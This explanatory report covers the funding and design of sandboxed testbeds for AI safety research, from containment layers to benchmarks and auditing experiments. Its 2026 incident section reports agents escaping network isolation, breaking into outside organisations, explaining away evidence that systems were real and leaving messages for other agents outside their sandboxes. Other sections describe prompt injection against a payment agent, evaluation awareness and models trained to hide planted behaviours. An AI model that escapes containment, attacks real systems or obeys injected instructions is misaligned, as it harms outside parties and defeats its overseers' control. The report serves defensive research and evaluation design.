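# Funding and design of sandboxed testbeds for AI safety research

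## What testbeds, sandboxes and deployable systems are

A sandboxed testbed is a contained environment where researchers let an AI system act, and sometimes fail, before anyone connects it to real users, money or infrastructure. They build testbeds because it would be irresponsible to wait for the behaviour that worries them most to appear in the real world, such as an agent emptying an account or breaking into a network. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text.

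In computer security, a sandbox restricts what an untrusted program can access. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) observe in *AI Sandboxes* that AI researchers also use the word for simulators, virtual copies of machines and supervised trials. They add that the shared name does little to help reviewers judge the evidence from any of these. Funders have the same problem, since two proposals for "a sandbox" may differ widely in cost and purpose.

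### The main terms, and an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a bank offers its business customers an AI agent that checks their suppliers' invoices against the customer's records and pays them. The agent reads documents from outsiders and can spend the company's money, which exposes the company to fraud. A fraudster can send an invoice with a changed account number, or hide an instruction in the file to pay at once. Security researchers call the hidden instruction an indirect prompt injection.

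A *sandbox* for this agent is a test environment with an enforced boundary that limits what the agent can reach or change. For example, the agent might work inside a mock bank that accepts its payments but doesn't forward them. *Containment* means the measures that stop actions inside the test from affecting anything outside it.

A *testbed* is shared experimental infrastructure on which researchers can test a class of AI systems repeatedly under stated conditions. The mock bank becomes a testbed once other groups can test their own payment agents or fraud detectors on it and compare results. The same software can be both a sandbox and a testbed. "Sandbox" refers to the boundary and "testbed" to the shared use, so a sandbox that one team builds for one experiment and then deletes is not a testbed.

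A *deployable system* is an AI system or safety tool built to run with real users, money or infrastructure. To be deployable, the invoice agent would need secure logins, audit records, support staff and someone responsible for wrong payments. A *live trial* is a supervised test in which an AI system acts on the real world within set limits. The bank might let the agent handle real invoices for twenty consenting firms, cap each payment at £500 and have a clerk approve each payment.

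*Fidelity* is how closely a test environment reproduces the features of real use that matter to the question asked. A mock bank with exact payment formats but crude invoices has high fidelity for a study of formatting errors and low fidelity for a study of fraud. *Transfer* is the degree to which a test result holds in real use. A result may not transfer if the model recognises that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and behaves differently. Researchers can check the test itself with a *planted flaw*, a fault they deliberately put into a system. For example, they might train the invoice agent to approve anything from one supplier, then see whether the test reveals it.

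### Neighbouring kinds of test environment

Singh and colleagues distinguish the related kinds by the boundary each one sets and the evidence it provides. The table applies their distinctions to the invoice agent. Its last row draws on *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), which surveys long, messy tests of agents, many of them in real settings.

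| Kind | A version for the invoice agent | What it can show | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: a fixed task, dataset and score | 1,000 labelled invoices and an accuracy figure | How agents compare on a narrow skill | Behaviour outside the protocol, or safety in use |
| Simulator: a model of part of the world | An imaginary firm whose cash and suppliers respond to each payment | How decisions play out over many steps, with repeatable variations | That a real firm would respond the same way |
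| Testbed: shared infrastructure for a class of systems | The mock bank, open to several research groups | Repeatable results under stated conditions | Anything general beyond the software and workload in the test |
| Cyber range: a contained network for attack and defence | A copy of the bank's network, with hired attackers | How an attack proceeds and what defenders notice | Customers' losses, unless the range links the break-in to payments |
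| Regulatory sandbox: a legal framework for supervised experiments | A trial on terms agreed with the financial regulator | How supervision works, and what the regulator should learn | That the agent is technically sound |
| Sandbox: a bounded environment with controls and records | The mock bank with sealed exits, full logs and a stop switch | What the agent did under the recorded conditions | What it would do outside them |
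| Live trial: supervised action in the real world | Capped payments for consenting firms | What the agent can do among real people and services | A clean ranking of agents, or reliability on a typical attempt |

The regulatory sandbox causes the most confusion because it may have no technical boundary. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) describes the sandboxes under the European Union's AI Act as supervised environments in which firms test systems with the competent authorities. Singh and colleagues warn against treating participation in such a sandbox as technical validation.

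The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the United Kingdom's financial regulator, runs a scheme similar to the invoice agent's live trial. It offers the scheme, AI Live Testing, with Advai, a company that specialises in testing AI systems. When the FCA (2026) announced the second group of eight firms, which included Barclays and the payments company GoCardless, it listed agentic payments among the uses under test. AI Live Testing is for firms with what the FCA (2026) calls mature proofs of concept that are nearly ready for the market. The FCA offers a separate Supercharged Sandbox for firms still exploring and experimenting.

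### The eight parts of a sandbox

Singh and colleagues write a sandbox as

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R),

where the letters stand for the system under test, the environment, the boundary, the inputs that the experimenter controls, monitoring, intervention, preserved evidence and residual risk. Their own example is a warehouse robot on a test stand, which grips a real load inside a guarded cell while a safety relay waits to cut in if the force grows too high. The same description fits software. For the invoice agent in its mock bank, the eight parts might be these:

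| Part | The invoice agent in its mock bank |
|---|---|
| U, system under test | One version of the language model, with its instructions and its tools for reading invoices, looking up suppliers and sending payments |
| E, environment | Invented companies with ledgers, supplier records and mailboxes, plus a mock payment service that answers as the bank's would |
| B, boundary | No network route to the real payment system, no working bank credentials and no real customer data |
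| C, inputs | Honest invoices, duplicates, altered account numbers, hidden instructions and delayed replies from the payment service |
| M, monitoring | A record of every tool call and message, with the ledger before and after each payment |
| I, intervention | A payment limit, a hold for human approval and a switch that stops the run |
| A, preserved evidence | The logs, the invoices used, the model version, the settings and every decision by a human approver |
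| R, residual risk | Fraud methods that nobody tried, the habits of real accounts staff, and any route out of the mock bank that the builders missed |

Some of the parts are easy to confuse. The boundary stays in place throughout the experiment, whereas an intervention happens when something goes wrong. The inputs the experimenter could use also differ from the ones the experimenter runs. For example, a generator may be able to produce a million kinds of false invoice, but the result is based only on the four hundred that the agent saw.

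Preserved evidence gets its own letter because a good apparatus can still leave a poor record. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a missing calibration file can make an otherwise complete trace of the robot's grip useless for a claim about safe contact. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be a missing record of the model version. Without that record, if the supplier updates the model halfway through the test, nobody can later tell which version made which payments.

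Residual risk is the least consistently defined of the eight. In the diagram, it is whatever crosses the boundary outward despite the controls, but in the robot example it also includes conditions that the test left out, such as contact with a person. Both belong on a funder's list, though leaks call for better containment and omissions for wider testing.

Writing the parts down also shows which claims the sandbox cannot support. The mock payment service replaces the real one, so a perfect run gives no evidence that the bank's own permission checks would stop a bad payment. Singh and colleagues reach the same conclusion about WebArena and ToolSandbox, two collections of practice websites and tools for testing agents. They grade the support for safe use of real accounts as "absent", because under their rule a claim is only as strong as the weakest piece of evidence it needs.

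### Two shops

Real projects do not always fit one category. Two shops managed by language models, one simulated and one physical, show where the definitions are hard to apply.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave a model $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The model searched for products, emailed wholesalers, set prices and sent a second agent to fill the machine. When it emailed a real wholesaler, another language model wrote the reply, using facts about the company from a web search. To simulate customers, the program calculated each product's daily sales from a normal price, a base level of sales and a sensitivity to price, all supplied by a language model, then adjusted them for the weekday, month, weather and chance. The score was the business's net worth at the end of a run, and each model had five runs.

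Vending-Bench is therefore a benchmark, because it fixes a task and a score, and also a simulator, because it models suppliers and buyers. It is a sandbox too, although a less closed one, because the agent can read about the real world through its search tool but its orders affect only the simulated one. In one run the agent misunderstood the delivery schedule, decided to close the business and, when the daily fee continued, tried to contact the FBI. With a working email account, it could have reached them. Similar simulations have followed, and *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulated supermarkets and online stores alongside Vending-Bench 2, a successor that covers a full simulated year.

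*Project Vend* followed with a live trial in a physical shop. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, its developer, which ran the trial with the evaluation company Andon Labs. The goods, customers and money were real, but the email tool was sandboxed. It could not send real messages, and Andon Labs staff played the wholesaler without telling the model.

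The agent lost money, largely because employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. A fashion for tungsten cubes also led it to sell metal items below cost. Vending-Bench could hardly have predicted this, because it simulated customers with a demand formula and they had no way to talk to the agent. More runs of the same simulation would have measured the agent's stock-keeping more precisely but still missed this weakness.

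Supervision provided much of the containment that a technical boundary provides in a sandbox. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) explains that in the second phase the agent had a web browser but no means of payment, so that a person had to check each purchase. When Andon Labs published its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had seven machines in various offices and more than 500 users. Its staff read almost every exchange with customers, and other language models searched the agents' longer records for misconduct. A human reviewer stopped one email in which an agent, prompted by a customer, tried to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

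Real customers did not guarantee high fidelity either. Many worked at AI companies and tried daily to fool the agents, which Andon Labs concedes may make the trial less realistic. The shopkeeper was also not a deployable system, though a live trial can be worth running on a system that nobody should yet deploy. Anthropic wrote after the first phase that it would not hire the agent, and after the second that the agents still needed a great deal of human support.

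Later trials have put more at risk. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Andon Labs gave an agent $100,000 and a three-year lease. According to Fortune (2026), the shop's two workers are formally employed by Andon Labs with guaranteed pay, which limits how much the agent's mistakes can harm them. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agent at the company's café there ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, a mistake that a simulation would reveal only if its designer had thought to model whether the kitchen had one.

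Kapoor and colleagues sort such cases without forcing each into one class. They ask whether the test involves live users or services, how long and complex the task is, how many tasks there are, whether people may step in, and whether the judges read the agent's logs closely or rely on a score. No single answer decides how a case is classified. They count a project in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler as an open-world evaluation, even though it was sandboxed, because it was one long task that people followed closely. They leave out Anthropic's search for security flaws in the Firefox browser, even though it had real results, because its main purpose was to fix the flaws.

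### Two meanings of "deployable"

A funder who wants "something deployable" may have a safety tool in mind. For the invoice agent, this could be a monitor that checks each proposed payment and holds suspicious ones. The grant then pays for protection, and its value depends on whether the monitor works, banks adopt it, and someone maintains it after the grant ends. Even a monitor that performs well in the laboratory protects nobody if no bank installs it, although the research behind it may still help others.

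If the funder instead means a live trial, the grant pays for evidence. The bank's trial with twenty firms would succeed if it showed that the agent was unfit for release, although the same result would be a failure for a product. The case for a live trial depends on whether real customers would reveal something that a sandbox would miss and that could change a decision. *Value of information* is the economists' term for how much a decision is expected to improve if the result is known beforehand. A funder that puts both kinds of project under one budget heading needs a common measure to compare a tool's adoption with a trial's findings.

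Funders of this work face three decisions. The first is whether to fund many cheap environments or fewer expensive systems fit for real use. Little published work on AI safety compares the two directly, so funders have to rely on the economics of research and explicit calculations as well as evidence from AI.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a funder, describes the work it wants in *Sandboxes and Testbeds*. It asks for environments that are scalable, faithful to frontier agents, valid outside the laboratory, safe and reproducible. It also invites research on the trade-off between scale and fidelity.

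The last decision is how to value a testbed. Its value depends partly on its *useful life*, the time during which it still separates better systems or methods from worse ones. It also includes *option value*, the value of being able to continue, change or stop a project after learning more. There may also be *benefits before first use*, which occur while people are still specifying, building or announcing the testbed. For instance, the designers of the mock bank must first list the payments the agent is forbidden to make, and the bank can use that list before the first experiment runs.

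## How a sandbox contains and records an experiment

Engineers build a boundary like the mock bank's from several layers of software and hardware, each of which stops something different. Agents are harder to contain than ordinary programs, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains why in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. Evaluators can't easily predict which tools a model will need, how skilled it will be, or whether it will pursue aims that nobody gave it.

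### The layers, from the process outwards

The innermost layer is the process, a single running program. The operating system can limit the memory it uses, the files it opens and the time it runs. These limits stop accidents such as a script that never ends, and they cost almost nothing and barely reduce the experiment's realism. They have to come from outside the program. The course notes *Sandboxing Agent Code* (2026) warn that code can ignore its own time limit or start further processes. The limits also work only if the operating system has no flaw the program can exploit. Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, has an option that runs an agent's commands in the same file system as the evaluation. AISI's *Sandboxes* restricts this option to evaluations that already run inside another sandbox.

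A container gives a program its own files and its own view of the machine, so the invoice agent's scripts can't read the researcher's documents or interfere with a parallel run. Containers start quickly and use few resources. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system that controls hardware and files, so a flaw in the kernel or a careless setting can expose the whole machine. AISI's *Sandboxing*, the manual for Inspect's sandboxes, advises against relying on a restricted user account inside the container, since a capable model may gain full control of the container. By default, Inspect also blocks agents from writing to folders on the host machine.

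Some engineers add a second kernel between the container and the host. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* describes one, gVisor, which handles most of a program's requests itself so that few reach the host's kernel. A gVisor sandbox still starts in tens of milliseconds, and one machine can hold hundreds, according to the documentation of Ray, software that spreads computing work over many machines.

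A virtual machine is a whole simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. Virtual machines start more slowly and use more memory and disk space, and their protection depends on how secure the hypervisor is. The slides of a 2026 conference talk, *LLMs Behind Bars*, rank lightweight virtual machines above gVisor and gVisor above plain containers. They recommend running a container inside a virtual machine, and they treat the slow start as a minor drawback because an operator can restore a saved snapshot. Inspect offers full virtual machines through a plugin that AISI intends for high-risk evaluations.

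A separate host is a physical or rented machine that runs only the experiment, so the owner's code and customer records are on other machines if an inner layer fails. This means paying for extra machines. Google's service for running containers, for example, requires at least one additional pool of machines, because the service's own programs must run apart from untrusted ones (Google Cloud, *Harden workload isolation with GKE Sandbox*). The layer assumes that the separate machines share nothing important with the rest of the organisation, such as a login system or a store of software packages. It also protects only the owner, so everyone else depends on the network rules.

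Network rules determine which addresses a program can reach. They keep an agent away from real people and services, but their main drawback is reduced realism. An invoice agent without internet access can't look up an unfamiliar supplier, and a hacking test without it leaves out resources that a human attacker would have. The rules also work only if something enforces them. *Kubernetes NetworkPolicies with Cilium and Hubble*, a tutorial from the hosting company centron, explains that in Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, a network policy has no effect unless the installed network software supports it.

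Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give a program access to a service. If the invoice agent reached the real bank with only a mock bank's token, it couldn't pay anyone from the customer's account. Fake credentials cost little, but some tests need a real service, such as a paid search engine. For these, *LLMs Behind Bars* recommends a go-between that adds a short-lived key to each request so that the agent never sees it, though someone has to build and maintain the go-between. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving each tool only the permissions it needs. These precautions assume that the agent can't find other credentials. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* therefore keeps sandboxes off the host's network, where they could get keys for the machine from the cloud provider's metadata service.

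AISI's sandboxing protocol sets the strength of isolation separately for the agent's tools, the host and the network. An invoice agent that can only read files, look up suppliers and request payments needs less host isolation than one that can write and run its own code. Either agent can do harm if its payment tool is connected to a real bank, however well the host is isolated.

### The model outside, its commands inside

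Inspect, which AISI released as open-source software in May 2024, keeps the model outside the sandbox, and the model may be on its developer's servers in another country. Inspect sends the conversation so far to the model, which replies with text. If the reply includes a tool call, for example to open an invoice, Inspect runs the command in the sandbox, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit.

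Because of this separation, the sandbox needs no connection to the model's servers and no key for them, so researchers can cut off its network access completely. The main log is also outside the sandbox, where the agent's commands can't ordinarily reach it. AISI adds that a team can change one part of the set-up without rebuilding the rest. For example, the invoice test could run in a container at first and move to a virtual machine when a more capable model arrives.

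Other evaluators can use Inspect instead of building all this themselves. AISI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own evaluation software after a three-month trial of Inspect. METR, a non-profit evaluator of advanced models, has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect.

The separation is incomplete because whatever the sandbox returns enters the program that runs the evaluation. AISI says that agents may in future use injection attacks to try to reach Inspect's own code, and that it is considering defences. *Sandboxing Agent Code* recommends treating every file from a sandbox as untrusted until someone has scanned and checked it.

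A more ordinary risk comes from the tools. AISI explains that a tool's code runs with the evaluation, outside the sandbox, and that only the work it explicitly sends to the sandbox runs inside. Inspect's web search tool, for instance, can reach the internet even when the container has no network access. A researcher who checked only the container would wrongly conclude that the agent was offline.

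### One run of the invoice agent

Suppose one run gives the agent twelve invoices, one with an altered account number. Inspect creates a fresh sandbox for every test case, copies in the files and runs a set-up script. Here it would start one container for the agent and another for the mock bank, on an internal network that connects them only to each other. The researchers should specify the exact version of each container image, the template from which Inspect makes a container, because a publisher can attach the same name to a newer image. Two runs a month apart may then differ even though nobody has changed the configuration.

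The set-up script gives the agent a token that only the mock bank accepts. The token should have the format of a real one, since an obvious fake could show the agent that this is a test. When the agent asks to open the first invoice, Inspect runs the command in the agent's container and returns the text. The agent then looks up the supplier and sends the mock bank a request to pay £1,840.

Inspect may repeat a command that takes too long. This is harmless when the command reads a file, but it could pay an invoice twice, and the ledger would then look as if the agent had made the duplicate payment. According to the manual, researchers should switch off these retries for any command whose repetition could change the result.

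During the run, Inspect can record the raw request to the model and the raw reply, as AISI explains in its guide to connecting models. Its trace logs show when each command began and ended. The mock bank keeps its own ledger, which the researchers need alongside Inspect's records because the two may disagree. The agent might write that it held the altered invoice while the ledger shows that it paid. A log can also be incomplete without warning. By default, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the end of any command output longer than 10 megabytes, and still report that the command succeeded. Qi and colleagues recommend labelling records by version, protecting them against undetected changes and removing personal data.

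The run stops when the agent finishes, reaches a limit, or crosses a threshold that the researchers set beforehand, such as £10,000 in total payments. If the agent lacks permission to open a file, Inspect reports the error to the agent, which can then try something else. If the connection to the container fails, Inspect ends the test case and marks it as an error, so the researchers can avoid counting an equipment fault as a failure by the agent.

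Before the reset, the researchers copy out the ledger, the logs and any files the agent made. Inspect then removes the containers and their network, although it can keep them if someone wants to examine them after a puzzling result. The next run starts from the image. The reset has to cover every place the agent could write, including the mock bank's database and any store that several runs share. Otherwise, data left by one agent becomes part of the next agent's test.

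### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was evaluating the agents' hacking ability in sandboxes that it had meant to keep off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had regained internet access by 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. They reached dozens of those servers and some private data, as well as parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day.

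One OpenAI team had already noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp its significance, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning in much of its other work but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though the company was judging its own tool and already knew what to look for. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an independent analysis. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7–13 July, which excludes the missed signs in May and most of the week before the alert.

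OpenAI has since built further network controls, intended to keep an agent off the internet even if one component is compromised. It is also moving untrusted code into more isolated sandboxes and using its models to test the boundaries with simulated attacks. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that six of 141,006 evaluation runs had led to break-ins at three outside organisations. The runs were hacking exercises in an environment built by Irregular, an evaluation company. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet, and neither company knew. The tests ran on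 dedicated machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems, but this isolation did not protect the outside organisations.

While collecting transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found more runs with internet access that its first search had missed, including a fourth incident from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic (2026) then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. In July it had written that the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise, but it later concluded that they had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic replayed parts of one run with clearer evidence, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A more accurate prompt might therefore not have prevented that incident.

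Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. It now wants hacking evaluations to have no internet access by default, and wants someone to verify this before each one begins. A live monitor must be able to end a run. Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model try to escape the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The model should be told not to use the internet, rather than told that there is none.

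AISI deliberately gave agents internet access in a hacking exercise, and switched off the model developers' filters against hacking, to measure the most that the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm, and the agents did not escape from their virtual machines. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is adding narrower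 network controls and live monitoring.

A broken task can waste computing time and, if the agent is persistent, become a containment problem. All three organisations found that some agents had been working on tasks they could not complete as intended. At OpenAI, 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. AISI's prompts sometimes wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, though some agents overstepped even with correct instructions. AISI and Anthropic have therefore added checks that an exercise is solvable.

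Agents at both OpenAI and AISI found and used messages that other agents had left outside their individual sandboxes. Deleting the sandboxes between runs would not have removed those messages.

### Measuring the network

Anthropic's incidents suggest that researchers should test what network access an experiment has instead of inferring it from the configuration file, which even a careful reader can misjudge. When Inspect generates this file for a Docker container, it blocks the network. If a researcher supplies a file, it replaces the generated one, including the block, and Docker allows outgoing internet traffic by default. METR's *Sandbox network isolation* warns that sandbox providers enforce network settings differently, and tells users to "verify isolation against the provider before relying on it".

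For the invoice agent, the measurement could be a short script that runs inside each container before every test. It would try to reach the bank's real payment system, a public website and a server that the researchers own, and all three attempts should fail. It would also try to reach the mock bank. That attempt should succeed, because otherwise the other failures might only mean that the script is broken. The researchers would then try every tool that runs outside the sandbox, record any traffic leaving the host and keep the results with the rest of the evidence. Models can also help look for mistakes. In a case study AISI published on 7 July, its engineers used frontier models to search their own research platform for misconfigurations.

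Such a check would probably have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's evaluations. It might not have prevented the OpenAI incident, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents exploited unknown flaws. Catching that kind of exploit requires monitoring traffic throughout the run. Monitors that read only the model's reasoning are not a full substitute because, unlike a record of outgoing connections, they depend on what the model writes. Anthropic found that one set of these monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitors treated that description as correct.

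AISI's network was open by design, so measuring it would have revealed nothing new. AISI needed to recheck an earlier judgement that open access was an acceptable risk, and says it did not do so quickly enough as models improved. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that it is hard to build a box that is secure against something much smarter than its builders. A testbed meant to last several years therefore needs money to retest its boundary whenever a stronger model goes inside.

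## How the tasks, simulated surroundings and scoring are made

Besides a secure boundary, researchers testing the invoice agent need invoices, a bank that keeps balances, suppliers who answer emails, and a rule for deciding whether each payment was right. They can use a language model to generate most of this during the test, or spend months building a working copy of an office. Methods that take less work are good enough for some questions, but every method can produce misleading results.

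### Environments for a single agent

The method that takes the least work is to have a language model imitate the tools, so that nobody has to program them. In ToolEmu, an environment from 2024, when the agent calls a payment tool, a language model writes a reply like the one a bank might send. A language model also judges how well the agent did. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *AgentDojo* that ToolEmu tested how agents handle vague instructions and that its approach is easy to extend. They consider it unsuitable for studying prompt injection, because a hidden instruction that hijacks the agent might also hijack the model that imitates the tool or the one that judges the result. The imitated bank also has no record of payments except the text so far, so it may report a balance that is inconsistent with earlier payments.

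Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo's four services as ordinary programs: an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank. The agent's tools read and change stored data, such as the bank's list of transactions. Each task has a short program that inspects the data before and after the run to decide whether the agent succeeded, and each attack has a similar program to decide whether the attacker did. The bank has 16 tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and nine attacks, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. Each pairing of a task with an attack is a test case, so there are 144 for the bank and 629 across the four services.

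The 2024 scores are outdated, but they show how such a test can mislead. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, since weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried. A low attack success rate can therefore be a sign of incompetence. The scores also depended on the wording of the attack. A message that addressed GPT-4o as "Claude" succeeded in 23.7 per cent of cases, compared with 45.8 per cent for one that used no name.

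One defence made the agent choose its tools before it read any untrusted data, which cut the attack success rate to 7.5 per cent. It can't help when the tools needed for the task are also enough to carry out the attack, as they were in 17 per cent of the test cases. The invoice agent always has such tools because its job is to make payments, so the 7.5 per cent average would be a poor guide to its risk.

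Researchers still use AgentDojo. *StepGuard* (2026) tests a safety filter on it and on AgentDyn, a newer environment where some third-party instructions are helpful. A filter that ignores every instruction in a document looks perfect if all of them are hostile, but a real invoice agent has to follow some, such as a supplier's request for a reference number on the payment.

Many agents work through websites, which are messier than scripted services. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code and a shop's management pages, built with open-source software and filled with data sampled from real sites. The copies have no tests to keep out bots, their pages don't change between experiments, and a script resets them. The best agent at the time, based on GPT-4, completed 14.41 per cent of the 812 tasks, and people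 completed 78.24 per cent. The tasks came from 241 templates with different details filled in, so the set is less varied than its size suggests.

Copied websites can have faults of their own. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, note that WebArena's sites limited how often an agent could make requests, which stopped agents from finishing some tasks. They also found that loose text matching inflated agents' results by 5.2 per cent. *WebATLAS* (2025) describes many of WebArena's tasks as impossible and cites the human score as evidence, although people also fail possible tasks. It uses a checked subset of 165 tasks.

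Copying websites has since become easier. *WebAnything* (2026) describes software that rebuilds real websites automatically, and the rebuilt sites support 12,984 tasks. The software works from what can be observed through a browser, so its version of anything that happens only on the site's servers, such as a bank's fraud checks, would be a guess.

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software firm, with its code, files, project tracker and chat system. A language model plays the agent's colleagues, each with a name, role and responsibilities. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours over more than two months creating the 175 tasks, or roughly 17 hours per task. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3 per cent of the tasks.

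The extra realism exposed behaviour that a simpler test would have missed. One agent couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to question, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's. Realism also added distractions. Agents that read pages as text got stuck on a welcome message in the file store because they failed to close it. This failure is relevant to whether agents are ready for office work, but it would interfere with a comparison of their accounting skill.

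Xu and colleagues mostly chose tasks that a program could check, so the test covers little open-ended work. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reused the simulated office as the base for a new test of agents with a large set of tools, which spreads the original cost over more research.

### Markets of many agents

None of these environments shows what happens when many agents deal with one another. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a market in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for businesses. A customer's agent can search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The customer's gain from a purchase is

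U = V × F − P,

where V is the value of having the request met, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, a customer who gets the right one for $18 gains $22, while a customer who pays $18 at a restaurant without the requested parking loses $18. The market's score is the sum of these gains.

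When the agents saw only the three best matches for each request, the best models came close to the highest possible score. With an ordinary search, raising the number of results from three to 100 cut the score by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, a bias that a test with one buyer and one seller couldn't have revealed. This bias made a seller's speed 10 to 30 times as valuable as its quality.

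Bansal and colleagues suspect that the harm from extra choice comes partly from their own design, since an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer early. A real market might rank or delay offers differently. The score counts only customers' gains, so a market whose low prices drove every seller out of business could score very well.

### Testbeds built round planted flaws

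A testbed can also test the people and tools meant to catch bad models. Checking whether an auditor found a planted flaw is much easier than checking whether a capable model is safe, because the model might behave well only while someone is checking. Aerospace engineers make a similar substitution when they test parts in wind tunnels and pressure chambers instead of launching a rocket each time. A regulator could also ask a developer to show that its tools find planted flaws before it releases a model.

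In a 2025 auditing experiment, four human teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model, and three found it. Such experiments are difficult to repeat because the teams know the answer afterwards. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time.

AuditBench is a set of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Each behaviour was planted in some copies with example conversations and in others with invented documents that described it. The copies were then trained not to confess, using one of two methods, which makes four models for each behaviour.

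The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model decided whether any of them was right. The researchers ran the audit 16 times for each pairing of model and tool, or 896 times per tool.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Some tools that examine a model's internal workings helped in particular cases. With one of them, the auditor detected a hidden bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 audits, up from one, although the tool added little overall.

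Results differed widely from the averages depending on how the models were trained. On models trained on documents, the best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of audits. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If the benchmark had included only document-trained models, the best tool would have seemed nearly ready for use. Nobody knows which way of planting a flaw best resembles how flaws arise by accident, so Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing tools on models with flaws planted in many ways.

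AuditBench warns that planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that develop more diffusely. The scoring is also generous, because the auditor can make nine wrong guesses without penalty and is told that there is something to find. The experiment didn't measure how often a tool raises a false alarm about a sound model, which an auditor at a bank would need to know. AuditBench is therefore better evidence about which tools to prefer than about how often an audit would catch a real problem.

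### Scenarios written by language models

Hand-built tests take a long time to make and can go out of date quickly. Anthropic says they go out of date because the questions may end up in the training data of later models, or because the models may become too capable for the test. It has released two tools, Petri and Bloom, that use language models to write and run new scenarios.

Petri turns a short instruction, called a seed, into a long conversation with a simulated user and simulated tools. It then scores and summarises the transcripts so that researchers can look for anything worrying. Bloom starts from one behaviour that a researcher names and measures how often and how severely it occurs across many generated scenarios. A researcher testing the invoice agent might use Petri to explore what happens when suppliers pressure it, and Bloom to estimate how often it exceeds its spending authority.

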